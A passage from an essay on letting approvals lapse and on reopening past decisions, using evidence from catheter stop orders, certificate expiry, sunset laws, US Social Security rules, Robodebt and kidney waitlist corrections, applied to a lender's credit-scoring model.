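Hospitals provide evidence from real work. A urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, stays in place until someone decides to remove it, and the risk of infection rises the longer it stays. The doctor's reason for ordering it may no longer apply a few days later.

The American physician Sanjay Saint told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, how he came to study the problem. On ward rounds he used to ask whether a patient's tubes could come out, and the junior doctors would ask him whether the patient even had a catheter. He wasn't sure, so they all lifted the sheet to check.

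The study that followed, *Are physicians aware of which of their patients have indwelling urinary catheters?* (2000), covered four American teaching hospitals. Researchers gave doctors and medical students a list of their own patients, asked which had had a catheter the day before, and compared the answers with an examination of the patients. Of 288 people, 256 responded. Because several people looked after each patient, the researchers had 319 answers about the 117 patients with catheters. The doctor or student did not know about the catheter in 28 per cent of those answers. The figure was 21 per cent for students and 38 per cent for the senior doctors in charge, though the difference between ranks could have been due to chance.

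Almost a third of the catheters had no good medical reason. For these, 41 per cent of answers were wrong, against 21 per cent for the justified ones. Approvals that should have ended were therefore more likely to be forgotten. One likely explanation is that staff stop mentioning a catheter once it no longer serves a purpose. Catheters may also have become unjustified because the doctors had forgotten them.

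### Reminders and stop orders

Hospitals have tried reminding staff that a patient still has a catheter, and they have tried stop orders, which direct staff to remove it unless there is a reason to keep it. Meddings and colleagues pooled 14 studies of both in *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010). With either measure, infections per 1,000 days of catheter use fell by 52 per cent, and the average patient had a catheter for 2.61 fewer days, a 37 per cent reduction.

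The reduction in days was statistically significant in the studies of stop orders but not in those of reminders. This doesn't show that stop orders work better, because the estimated effect of reminders was larger (1.54 standard deviations against 0.30), though too imprecise to rule out chance. One of the simpler reminders, a note in the patient's chart, reduced the proportion of time that patients had catheters by 7.6 per cent, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Did you remember to remove the patient's urinary catheter?* (2005).

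A randomised trial published in 2008 tested stop orders for urinary catheters with 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals. Some patients had a prewritten order to remove the catheter if none of the listed reasons for keeping it applied, and the others had usual care. The stop orders cut unjustified catheter use by 1.69 days per patient and total use by 1.34 days. Yet 19.0 per cent of patients with stop orders developed a urinary infection, against 20.2 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. MDedge, a medical news service, suggested that the trial may have found no clear difference because urine cultures were missing, the researchers had not controlled for antibiotics, or 1.34 days was too small a reduction to matter.

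The trial gives good evidence that a stop order ends stale approvals sooner, but none that patients were healthier as a result. It was too small to rule out a worthwhile health benefit.

### What carries over to software

After a stop order, somebody still has to take the catheter out. *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators*, based on interviews with intensive-care nurses in Saudi Arabia, found that nurses waited for a doctor's approval even when hospital rules let them remove a catheter themselves, because they wanted to avoid an argument. The lender can prevent this problem if its engineers build the end date into the scoring service, because the model then stops on that date without anyone having to confront the head of personal loans.

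Giving one group clear responsibility seems to help. *Nursing protocols to reduce urinary tract infection caused by indwelling catheters* reviewed three American protocols that gave this responsibility to intensive-care nurses. In one unit, infections fell from 5.1 to 2.0 per 1,000 catheter-days. The studies were observational, so other changes at the time may have contributed.

In other ways, software is harder. A doctor can check for a catheter by lifting the sheet, but the head of validation can't see who is using a score without a record of which programs request it. Doctors visit their patients every day, but a year after an approval, half of the people who signed it may have changed jobs. Removing a catheter is also usually quick and reversible, unlike switching off the only system that pays a benefit.

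Organisations may also overestimate how much checking they do. In *Implementation of the updated 2015 Commission for Hospital Hygiene and Infection Prevention*, a survey of 37 hospital wards in Frankfurt, 36 said they reassessed the need for each catheter daily, but only a third of the wards documented it. Without records, an auditor could not tell whether the other wards had done the reassessments.

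The closest medical equivalent of a true lapse is an order that expires by itself. *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections* (2021) is a registered trial in which some catheter orders expired after 48 hours unless staff acted, while others had no expiry. The trial enrolled 79,369 participants at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals and finished in April 2023. Its registry entries include the design but not the results.

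Weaker evidence comes from an academic medical centre that introduced four measures in turn between 2011 and 2015: staff training, electronic tracking of catheters, an alert to doctors, and finally orders that expired. Infections fell throughout, from 9.06 to 1.65 per 10,000 patient-days. But the last measure also made doctors consider alternatives and select a reason for each new catheter, so the effect of expiry alone is unknown.

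### Who has to remember

With an ordinary review date, the head of validation loses little if the January review is missed. The applicants whom the model misjudges don't know that a review was due. The head of personal loans might remember, but she is happy with the model as it is.

Under a lapse rule, the head of personal loans can't keep using the model unless the committee renews the approval, so she has a strong reason to remember the date and collect the evidence for renewal. The main argument for lapse is that it makes the party that wants to continue responsible for remembering, and that party usually has more staff and information than the people on the other side of the decision. American federal agencies used to rely on a similar idea in their three-year security authorisations.

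A date on its own would make this a reckless policy. For the lender, a workable lapse might have the following parts.

- An end date of 15 January, which the scoring service checks before it produces each score.
- Notices 90, 30 and 7 days before the end date, to both the head of validation and the head of personal loans. They go to job titles, in case either person has left.
- Fresh reasons for renewal. The head of personal loans has to submit the repayment record of the past year's borrowers and a current list of everyone who uses the score. The committee can't renew by citing last year's tests.
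- A grace period of two weeks, available once, and only if she has already applied for renewal. During it, the model may accept applicants but may not refuse them.
- A fallback service, in which staff decide applications by hand.

The list of users would show that the card team was one of them, which nobody had suspected. An organisation is most likely to neglect the fallback. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a month and each takes half an hour to read, it needs 500 hours of staff time a month, or between three and four full-time people. A lender without those people can't realistically stop using the model, and a committee that knows this will renew the approval regardless of the evidence.

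Whether lapse is worthwhile also depends on how many forgotten approvals are stale. Suppose stopping a sound model by mistake costs the lender $20,000, because managers notice within a day, while a stale model that runs unnoticed for another year does $400,000 of harm to the lender and its applicants. If *s* of 100 forgotten approvals are stale, forgetting costs $400,000 × *s* without lapse and $20,000 × (100 − *s*) with it. (This leaves out the cost of stopping a stale model, which the lender should have stopped anyway.) The two are equal when *s* is about 4.8, so lapse is the better rule if more than about one forgotten approval in twenty is stale.

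Swapping the two costs might be right for a hospital alarm that has no substitute. Letting approvals lapse is then better only if more than 95 per cent of them are stale. The figures are invented, and the harm to refused applicants is particularly hard to put a figure on. But the calculation shows why a rule that suits a loan model could be dangerous in intensive care.

### Validity conditions from aviation

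Zietsman wants the written instructions that govern AI systems, including AI agents' standing prompts, to follow the rules for tools that help certify aircraft software. Those rules put the burden of proof on the company when a tool's operating environment changes. If the tool itself changes, the company has to analyze which parts of the earlier qualification are still valid and then qualify the tool again.

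Under this scheme, a change of any size matters if it affects the relation between the tool's output and the purpose of the certification. This is a useful way to think about materiality. The lender could redesign the whole screen where staff see the score without changing what the score means. Counting borrowers as defaulting after 60 days instead of 90 might take only one line of code, but it would require a review of every past test of the model.

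Zietsman also suggests that an approval should list its assumptions and end when one fails, even if no date has passed and no listed event has occurred. His example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a reference table for every possible input, but the table assumes perfect sensors and cooperative behaviour from other aircraft. If the sensors are poor, the assurance no longer holds, even though the network still matches the table. Zietsman concedes that this third kind of limit is less developed than dates and events, because someone would have to work out how to monitor each assumption.

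Zietsman's main evidence is a set of 34 documents that people use to govern AI systems, none of which stated a condition or date on which it would expire. The raters were five AI models applying his own checklist, and he acknowledges some circularity in designing a test and then finding that others fail it. The circularity matters less for this result than for his broader quality scores, because it is easy to check whether a document has an end date. The lack of data on outcomes is a more serious gap. Nobody has tested whether systems with expiring instructions cause fewer problems than others, and Zietsman calls for research that links the scores to actual failures.

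Zietsman claims only that a stated limit gives people something to check and an auditor something to enforce. That is a good answer to a critic who might see little point in an end date because a document can't control what an unpredictable AI system does.

### Deployment certificates and expiring permissions

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital licence for each high-risk use of an AI system. The licence would record the permitted use, any conditions, a code that identifies the supporting evidence, and an expiry date. The issuer could suspend or revoke it before it expired if there was a serious incident, the evidence turned out to be wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or a regulator raised its standards. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could look up whether the licence was still in force.

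To obtain approval, a system would need to reach a minimum score on each of five measures: risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The paper's definitions need work, however. It defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm but then requires a risk score above a threshold, which makes sense only if a higher score means a safer system.

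Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate. An insurer would be a good party to keep track of renewals, because it pays if something goes wrong. He also writes that a system which drifts out of compliance would "automatically" become legally and economically unusable. That would be true only if the law or the insurance contract required the certificate and someone measured the drift. The proposal has a single author and reports no trial, and its timetable, in which insurers start to adopt the scheme in 2026 or 2027, is speculative.

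It may be most natural to approve AI agents for one task at a time. Ordinary software already uses short-lived permissions. OAuth, for example, is a common standard for letting one program act on a person's account with another company. It gives the program an access token, a code that usually stops working after a limited time. The lender could let an agent read an applicant's bank statements until staff decide on the loan or seven days pass, whichever comes first.

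The date is necessary because the permission would otherwise last until somebody declared the task finished. If the agent does this, it controls the length of its own permission, and if a busy employee does it, the permission will last until she remembers. Many existing systems also have a loophole that lets a program exchange a second code for a new access token without asking the user again, so the permission can continue for months even though each token expires on time. Experience with OAuth therefore shows that short permissions are technically feasible, but it doesn't show that people reconsider a permission when it ends.

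### When the wrong thing stops

When approvals lapse unless renewed, an oversight may stop something useful. Suppose a hospital approves an antibiotic for three days, and the pharmacy puts a renewal sticker in the paper chart on the second day. The doctors order drugs on a computer and never open the chart. On the fourth day the doses stop, and the patient goes without the drug until a nurse asks why.

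The catheter studies give some idea of how often stop orders lead to this kind of mistake. In the Ontario trial, staff had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6 per cent of patients with stop orders and 7.0 per cent of the others. Meddings and colleagues also found similar rates with and without reminders or stop orders. These results are reassuring, but the Ontario trial was too small to rule out even a doubling of the rate. Its stop orders also required someone to check the patient against a list of reasons before removing the catheter, and a purely automatic expiry has no such check.

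Missed expiry dates have caused bigger failures in computer networks. A security certificate lets one computer confirm the identity of another, and it has an end date. In December 2018, customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for most of a day, and networks in other countries also had problems. Ericsson, which supplied the equipment, traced the fault to an expired certificate in its software. Someone had missed the end date, and the equipment was no less safe than it had been the day before.

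At the credit-reporting company Equifax, a safeguard lapsed while the system it protected kept running. Equifax used a device to inspect its network traffic for signs of attack. When the device's certificate expired, it stopped inspecting encrypted traffic but still let that traffic through. Attackers took personal data for more than two months in 2017, and staff noticed the suspicious traffic only after they renewed the certificate. The lender could make the same mistake if its monitoring program's permission to read applications expired before the model's approval did.

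The industry has responded by making certificates expire more often. Under rules agreed by browser makers and certificate issuers, the maximum life of a public website's certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026, and it will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Few organisations could renew that often by hand, so software has to do it, which should also mean fewer forgotten dates. Automatic renewal works for certificates because a program can check the relevant fact, such as whether the applicant controls the web address, but a program can't judge whether a loan score is a fair way to set card limits. If the lender automated its renewals to avoid outages, the approval would be extended indefinitely despite its end date.

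### Sunset laws in American states

American states have tried automatic expiry on a large scale. A sunset law closes a state agency or programme on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Supporters hoped to get rid of agencies that had outlived their purpose, but the reviews took a great deal of legislators' and officials' time, and most agencies survived them. By 1990 around a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

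Texas kept its law and reviews most agencies about once every twelve years. Legislators and members of the public sit on a commission whose staff study each agency and recommend changes before the legislature votes on whether to renew it. Most agencies continue, often with new rules or duties.

Critics take this record as evidence that renewal is routine, while defenders think the agencies deserved to continue and improved because they had to prepare for review. The renewal rate can't settle the argument, since a careful legislature and a careless one might both renew nine agencies out of ten. A more useful measure would be how often renewal led to changes that would not have happened otherwise. The lender should apply the same measure to its own committee, because reviewers can approve a renewal without examining anything.

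A deadline also gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017, a bill to continue several Texas agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, failed amid a dispute over unrelated legislation, and the governor called a special session to renew them. In 2019, legislators could not agree on a bill to move the work of the State Board of Plumbing Examiners to another agency, and the session ended without a renewal, even though almost nobody had argued for ending plumber licensing. The governor kept the board operating by executive order, using emergency powers that dated from a hurricane, and the legislature renewed it in 2021.

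Texas law gives an abolished agency up to a year to wind down, so the plumbing board would not have closed right away. That left time to save it, but also let legislators miss the deadline without immediate consequences.

### Answers to the costs

Defenders of letting approvals lapse can argue that an accidental stop is at least easy to notice. O2 knew within hours that something was wrong, whereas a lender can run a stale model for years. Their argument rests partly on outages being short, and it holds only if people can tolerate an outage while it lasts.

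They can also limit what stops when an approval lapses. The lender's approval might fall back from "accept and refuse" to "accept only" instead of ending. A hospital could keep an unrenewed alarm running but require the chief medical officer to sign for it every week, which keeps patients protected while putting the burden on the people who want to continue. Staggered end dates would prevent forty models from stopping in the same week. These measures cost money and weaken the threat of lapse, so an organisation has to decide how much disruption it will accept in return for being reminded to check.

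Routine renewal is harder to address. Requiring fresh evidence helps, because the head of personal loans must at least produce the list of users, and a named person becomes responsible for the renewal. But she prepares the case for renewal and also wants it approved, so she has no reason to look for applicants whom the model wrongly refused. Letting approvals lapse ensures that someone will remember the date, but the lender still needs the case to be read by someone who doesn't share her interest in renewal.

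The argument for letting approvals lapse is weakest when the approval concerns a person. In 2023, after a pause during the pandemic, American states resumed checking eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They removed millions of people for reasons such as missing paperwork, without having found them ineligible. As the theory recommends, the people who wanted to stay covered had to remember to renew. Many of them had moved house, were ill, or had never seen the letter. It is reasonable to expect a lending department with a validation team and three advance notices to remember, but often unreasonable to expect the same of a patient.

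## Leaving approved decisions closed

Suppose the lender approved a man's loan in March, and he bought a delivery van with the money and quit his warehouse job. In October the lender discovers that its model overrated applicants like him and that a sound model would have rejected him. If the lender could now demand full repayment, he would lose the van, and he couldn't return to his old job because the warehouse has filled it. He had answered every question on the form truthfully and relied on the approval.

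People who would leave approved decisions closed are worried about recipients who rely on them. A loan, benefit or licence is useful partly because the recipient can plan around it. If the organisation could revoke it retroactively whenever the evidence changed, a careful recipient would have to keep some of the money in reserve. The decision would then be less useful to everyone, including people whose cases nobody ever reopened.

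Reopening old decisions also takes a lot of staff time. A benefits agency that spends an hour on each of 100,000 old decisions needs about 60 staff for a year. If one decision in a hundred was wrong, the agency spends 100 hours for each error it corrects, and 99 people get a worrying letter for every person whose result changes.

Later evidence can be worse than the evidence behind the original decision. Payslips go missing, employers close and people forget which weeks they worked. A reviewer of a five-year-old claim may know less about the claimant than the official who approved it, even with better software.

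An appeal avoids most of these problems because the affected person chooses whether to start one. She knows how much the result matters to her and whether she can face the process. For example, an applicant who borrowed elsewhere a week after a lender refused her may prefer to hear no more about it.

These points concern decisions about people. People don't make choices such as leaving a job because a lender's committee approved a scoring model, so finality is a poor reason to keep using an outdated model. Finality is also a weaker argument for leaving a decision closed when everyone expects it to change, as when Spanish authorities repeatedly score the same person's risk.

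The main reply is that a person can't base an appeal on a change she hasn't heard about. The woman the lender refused in March knows the result, but not that the lender has since withdrawn the model. By the time she finds out, the deadline to appeal may have passed. A defender of finality could accept a duty to write to her about the flaw and let her decide what to do. This would preserve her choice only if the letter reaches her and she understands it.

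### Time limits in American Social Security

In the US Social Security system, which pays retirement and disability benefits, a person who doesn't ask for further review in time loses the right to that review, and the decision becomes final (section 404.987 of the federal regulations, reproduced by Casemine). The agency may still reopen the decision on its own initiative or at the person's request. The permitted grounds narrow as the decision gets older (Social Security Administration, *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening*).

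| Time since the notice of the initial determination | Grounds for reopening |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | Any reason |
| Up to four years | Good cause |
| Any time | Fraud or "similar fault", and a list of specific situations, such as the discovery that a person whom the agency believed dead is alive |

eCFR's *§ 404.989 Good cause for reopening* defines good cause as new and material evidence, a clerical error in computing benefits, or an error that is clear on the face of the evidence the agency originally considered. For Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme for people with little money, the good-cause period is two years instead of four.

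One of the grounds without a time limit lets the agency correct a clerical error only if the decision was unfavourable to the claimant. If a clerk's addition error leaves a retired woman with $80 a month too little and she notices after six years, the agency can still correct the decision. If the same error had given her $80 a month too much, the agency would need another ground, such as fraud, to correct it after six years.

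Under the regulations, a change of legal interpretation alone is also not good cause for reopening a decision. A man whose claim failed three years ago because officials misread a rule can't reopen it just because they now read the rule correctly. The exclusion protects the agency from redoing hundreds of thousands of cases after a single ruling, but it leaves his claim denied because of the agency's mistake.

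Under the regulations, the agency "may" reopen a case that meets the conditions, but a claimant with new and material evidence has no guarantee that it will. The Social Security Administration's *I-3-9-1. Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*, part of its manual for hearings and appeals, describes a more generous general practice, in which the responsible office will usually reopen a decision if the grounds and time limits fit.

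### Disability reviews

An award of disability benefits stays open in a different way, because the agency conducts continuing disability reviews to check whether the recipient still qualifies. If it expects her condition to improve, the review usually comes every 6 to 18 months, according to AllLaw's *What Is a Continuing Disability Review?* If improvement is possible but hard to predict, she can expect a review at least every three years, and if improvement is unlikely, every five to seven years.

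The regulation reproduced in Chan Robles' *§ 404.1590 When and how often we will conduct a continuing disability review* lists scheduled reviews and events that can bring a review forward. These events include substantial earnings on the person's wage record, her own report that she has recovered or gone back to work, and a plausible report, from someone in a position to know, that she is no longer disabled.

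The agency ordinarily can't stop a recipient's disability benefits just because a new examiner disagrees with the old one. It has to find medical improvement that relates to her ability to work. MassLegalServices' *Continuing Disability Reviews (CDRs)* (2014) defines medical improvement as any decrease in the medical severity of her impairments since the most recent favourable decision. Suppose an examiner approved her in 2021 because a back injury limited her to an hour of sitting. If the medical findings are the same in 2024, a new examiner who would have refused her in 2021 must generally continue her benefits.

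Congress wrote this standard into law in 1984, after the agency stopped benefits for many people in the early 1980s and a large number of them won their benefits back on appeal. The agency can still end benefits without medical improvement in some cases, such as when the person obtained them by fraud or when substantial evidence shows that the earlier decision was wrong.

The agency must also tell the person that a review has begun and why, and that she may submit evidence. If a medical review goes against her, payments generally stop no earlier than the month of the notice. Losing future income may be a disaster for her, but she doesn't have to return money she has already spent on rent.

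### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government reopened hundreds of thousands of past welfare payments with an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on what they had earned that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

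In a simplified example, a student works full time from July to December and earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then stops work, starts her course and receives a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly reporting no earnings. While on the benefit, she can earn $100 a fortnight before her payment is reduced by 50 cents for every extra dollar.

| | July to December | January to June |
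|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings assumed by the software | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit received | None | Full rate |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | None | $200 |

The software divides her $13,000 by 26 and gets $500 a fortnight. That is $400 over the limit, so it calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $2,600. A 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to $2,860, although she owes nothing. The errors don't cancel out, because she drew no benefit in the months when the average was lower than her real pay.

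Averaging would have been roughly right for someone with a steady wage all year, but many people need income support because they don't have one. In The Conversation, the expert who examined averaging for the government's later inquiry singled out students, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't line up.

The comparison with tax data predated Robodebt and was a reasonable review trigger. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. A discrepancy, which had previously been a reason to investigate,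 could now create a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

Recipients often could not disprove a debt. They had to account for earnings up to five years back, but the department had advised them on its website to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses and left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The inquiry's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, concluded that if the pilot results held at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

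The department went ahead, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online version of the scheme. It recovered money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using debt collectors. The inquiry knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

### Appeals that changed one case at a time

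Robodebt is strong evidence for leaving approved decisions closed, since most of the harm would not have occurred if the government had not reopened old payments. It is also evidence against relying on appeals.

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the notices didn't explain how the department had calculated it. Some managed to, and tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove what a person had earned. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It didn't appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling it couldn't ignore. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so recipients had no practical way to learn that others had won on identical facts.

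Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

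The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. The court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judgment).

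The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), whose overview describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", made 57 recommendations. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that experts be able to examine the rules the software follows. It also recommended that staff not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. It called on the government to restore the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts that it had abolished in 2016, and on the tribunal's successor to publish its significant first-level decisions.

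In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million for Robodebt's victims, in addition to their refunds. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach set aside the approval of the first settlement, with both sides' consent, and approved a second worth up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Beach reasoned that reopening would not harm anyone who had relied on the 2021 orders, partly because the government had agreed not to take back the money it had paid under the first settlement.

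### Corrected waiting times for kidney transplants

American hospitals use a formula and a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a higher number means healthier kidneys. A patient who isn't yet on dialysis starts building up waiting time for a transplant when her eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time affects who is offered a kidney.

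For years, common versions of the formula raised the result for Black patients. One widely used version multiplied it by about 1.16. A Black patient who would have scored 18 without the adjustment scored about 21 and could not start her waiting time, while a patient of another race with the same blood test result, age and sex could.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant policy, banned race-based formulas starting in July 2022. The ban applied only going forward, so new patients got the right result, but a Black patient who had joined the list two years late because of the old formula was still two years behind.

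In December 2022 the OPTN's board unanimously approved a retroactive correction, which took effect on 5 January 2023, according to the OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Transplant programmes, not their patients, were responsible for the corrections. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network, explains in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* that every programme had to identify the Black candidates whose starting date had depended on the old formula, check whether they should have qualified sooner under a race-neutral formula, and apply for a correction. By 3 January 2024, each programme had to confirm that it had assessed its list, submitted the corrections and notified its candidates.

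The American Kidney Fund reports that over 21,000 people had their waiting times corrected, gaining just over a year and a half on average. UNOS counted 506 people with corrected times who received a kidney in the first six months. *Race-neutral formulas show promise in kidney transplant wait lists*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the checking done on one local list of 800 to 850 patients. Staff identified 236 Black patients for review and found that 138 were eligible, with an average gain of 619 days.

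A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which the American Kidney Fund summarises, associated the policy with a modest increase in transplants among Black patients, about five more for every 1,000 listings. This association doesn't prove that the policy caused the whole increase, and waiting time is only one of several things that determine who gets a kidney.

For some individuals the correction was large. Good Morning America reported on a patient named Evans, whose waiting time had begun in April 2019. In 2023 she received a letter that moved the start back to 2015, which put her at eight years when the average wait for her blood type was four to five. "I could've [had] a kidney already," she said. She could not have known from her own experience that a multiplier in a formula had taken four years off her recorded waiting time. An appeal procedure would have been useless to her until somebody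 explained this, and by then the hospital could just as easily correct the date itself.

The correction applied to candidates on the waiting list, so it came too late for anyone who had died before the hospital reached their file.

### Evidence, proof and the risk of losing

Robodebt and the kidney correction both applied a formula to old records, years after the original decisions. The American disability review is a useful third case because it can go against the person, unlike the kidney correction.

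| | Robodebt | Kidney correction | Disability review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Yearly earnings, spread evenly | Old test results, recalculated | Current medical findings |
| Who had to make the case | The recipient | The hospital | Mainly the agency |
| Worst result for the person | A debt for money already spent | No change to her waiting time | No future benefits |

The kidney programmes used evidence at least as good as the original. They returned to the patient's own blood tests and removed an assumption about her race. Robodebt replaced the income a person had reported for each fortnight with an assumption that she earned the same amount in every fortnight. Newer evidence isn't automatically better, so a reviewer can ask whether it describes the person at the time of the decision more closely than the old evidence did.

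The burden of proof determines what happens to people who don't answer. Under Robodebt, they were given a debt. In the kidney correction, a patient who never opened her mail could still move up the list, because the hospital had to check her record. The Royal Commission raised a related problem with approvals that lapse. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, can mark a person's file to show that she is vulnerable, and the Commission recommended that this marker not expire automatically. Staff should remove it only when the person, or evidence about her, confirms that she is no longer vulnerable.

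Whether a person could lose something in a review matters because reviewers make mistakes even with good evidence. If a hospital wrongly decided that Evans didn't qualify for a correction, she would be no worse off, but someone could lose a tax refund they needed for rent because of a mistake about a welfare debt. It is therefore reasonable to require stronger evidence for reopening a decision when the review could hurt the person than when it could only help.

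### A rule that only helps the person

These differences suggest a rule that an organisation may change a past decision retroactively only in the person's favour. Any change against them would apply only from then on, with notice. This rule would have blocked Robodebt and allowed the kidney correction. The delivery driver would keep his loan on its original terms, and the lender would rescore the woman it refused in March.

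The rule needs an exception for dishonesty. A man who hid a full-time job while collecting benefits has no fair claim to keep them just because the agency found out late. Social Security can reopen a decision at any time for fraud or similar fault. The exception must be narrow, and the agency should have to prove the dishonesty. Robodebt added its 10 per cent penalty as though every alleged debtor had failed to report income, without evidence that any particular person had.

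Correcting underpayments but not overpayments also costs the agency money. Suppose a formula error underpaid 10,000 people by $500 each and overpaid another 10,000 by the same amount. Correcting both groups would cost the agency nothing apart from the work, while correcting only the underpaid would cost $5 million. Correcting neither would avoid even the cost of the work, which may tempt an agency with a fixed budget.

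The rule is hardest to apply when one person's gain is another's loss. There are far fewer kidneys than patients, so every candidate who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else, although nobody lost waiting time. Most people would accept this because the others had been ahead only through an error. Social Security faces a harder case when a second person claims on the same earnings record and the new claim reduces the first person's benefit. Its regulations then allow reopening at any time, and a rule that protected only the first claimant would leave the second with nothing.

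Even a payment in someone's favour can have a cost. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people on income support needn't report their settlement payment as income but must report changes to their bank balances and assets, which could affect their benefits. Some might reasonably want advice before accepting the money. An organisation can make the correction itself and let the person decline it. The person then keeps the choice that defenders of appeals value without having to discover the error.

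The rule also weakens the organisation's incentive to look for mistakes. A benefits agency that can't recover overpayments but must make up underpayments can only lose money by checking its old files, and the people it underpaid don't know to complain. The kidney policy avoided this problem because the OPTN required every transplant programme to search its own list and confirm by a set date that it had done so.

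## Fixed dates and events compared

The OPTN could set a single date for its kidney correction because it already knew what was wrong with the old formula. An organisation that doesn't know whether an approval is out of date has to decide how often to check, and every review takes resources, even if it finds nothing.

A simple cost model helps to compare fixed dates with event triggers. It has four quantities:

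- *c*, the cost of one review
- *r*, the average number of times a year that an approval goes stale
- *h*, the harm that a stale approval does per year until someone finds it
- *T*, the time between reviews, in years

### How often to review

A lender that reviews a model every T years pays for 1/T reviews a year, which cost c/T. An approval may go stale at any time between two reviews, so on average a stale one stays in force for half an interval. The expected harm is r × h × T/2 a year, and adding the two costs gives:

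Yearly cost = c/T + rhT/2

More frequent reviews cost more but reduce harm. The sum of the review cost and the harm is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2c/(rh)).

As an invented example, suppose a review of the lender's mortgage model costs $15,000, the approval goes stale once every five years on average (r = 0.2), and a stale approval does $600,000 of harm a year to the lender and its applicants. The best interval between reviews is then √(30,000 ÷ 120,000), or half a year.

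| Interval | Cost of reviews per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $180,000 | $5,000 | $185,000 |
| Three months | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Six months | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| One year | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |

The lender doesn't need precise estimates to use the formula. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25 per cent. Because the formula takes a square root, misjudging the harm by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

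The choice of whose harm to count matters more. If applicants bear three-quarters of the harm and the lender ignores their share, *h* falls to $150,000 and the formula gives a yearly review. That schedule suits the lender, but it raises the total cost to everyone from $60,000 to $75,000 a year.

The model also makes some assumptions that may not hold:

- Approvals go stale at a constant rate. A recession would break this assumption by making many models stale at once.
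- A stale approval does the same harm every month, starting on the day it goes stale.
- Every review finds a stale approval, and the harm stops that day.
- Approvals rarely go stale within a single interval.

The formula needs the last assumption because it doesn't account for the fact that a stale approval can't go stale again, and so overstates the harm. With six-monthly reviews, an approval has about a 10 per cent chance of going stale in any one interval, and the error is under 2 per cent. With reviews every three years, the chance is 45 per cent, and the formula gives a yearly cost of $185,000 when the exact figure is about $154,000.

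The assumption that reviews always work is more doubtful. If a review catches only half of stale approvals, then under a six-monthly schedule a stale approval stays in force for an average of nine months instead of three, and the yearly cost doubles to $120,000. A lender with poor reviews might save more by improving them than by changing how often it holds them.

### Adding an event trigger

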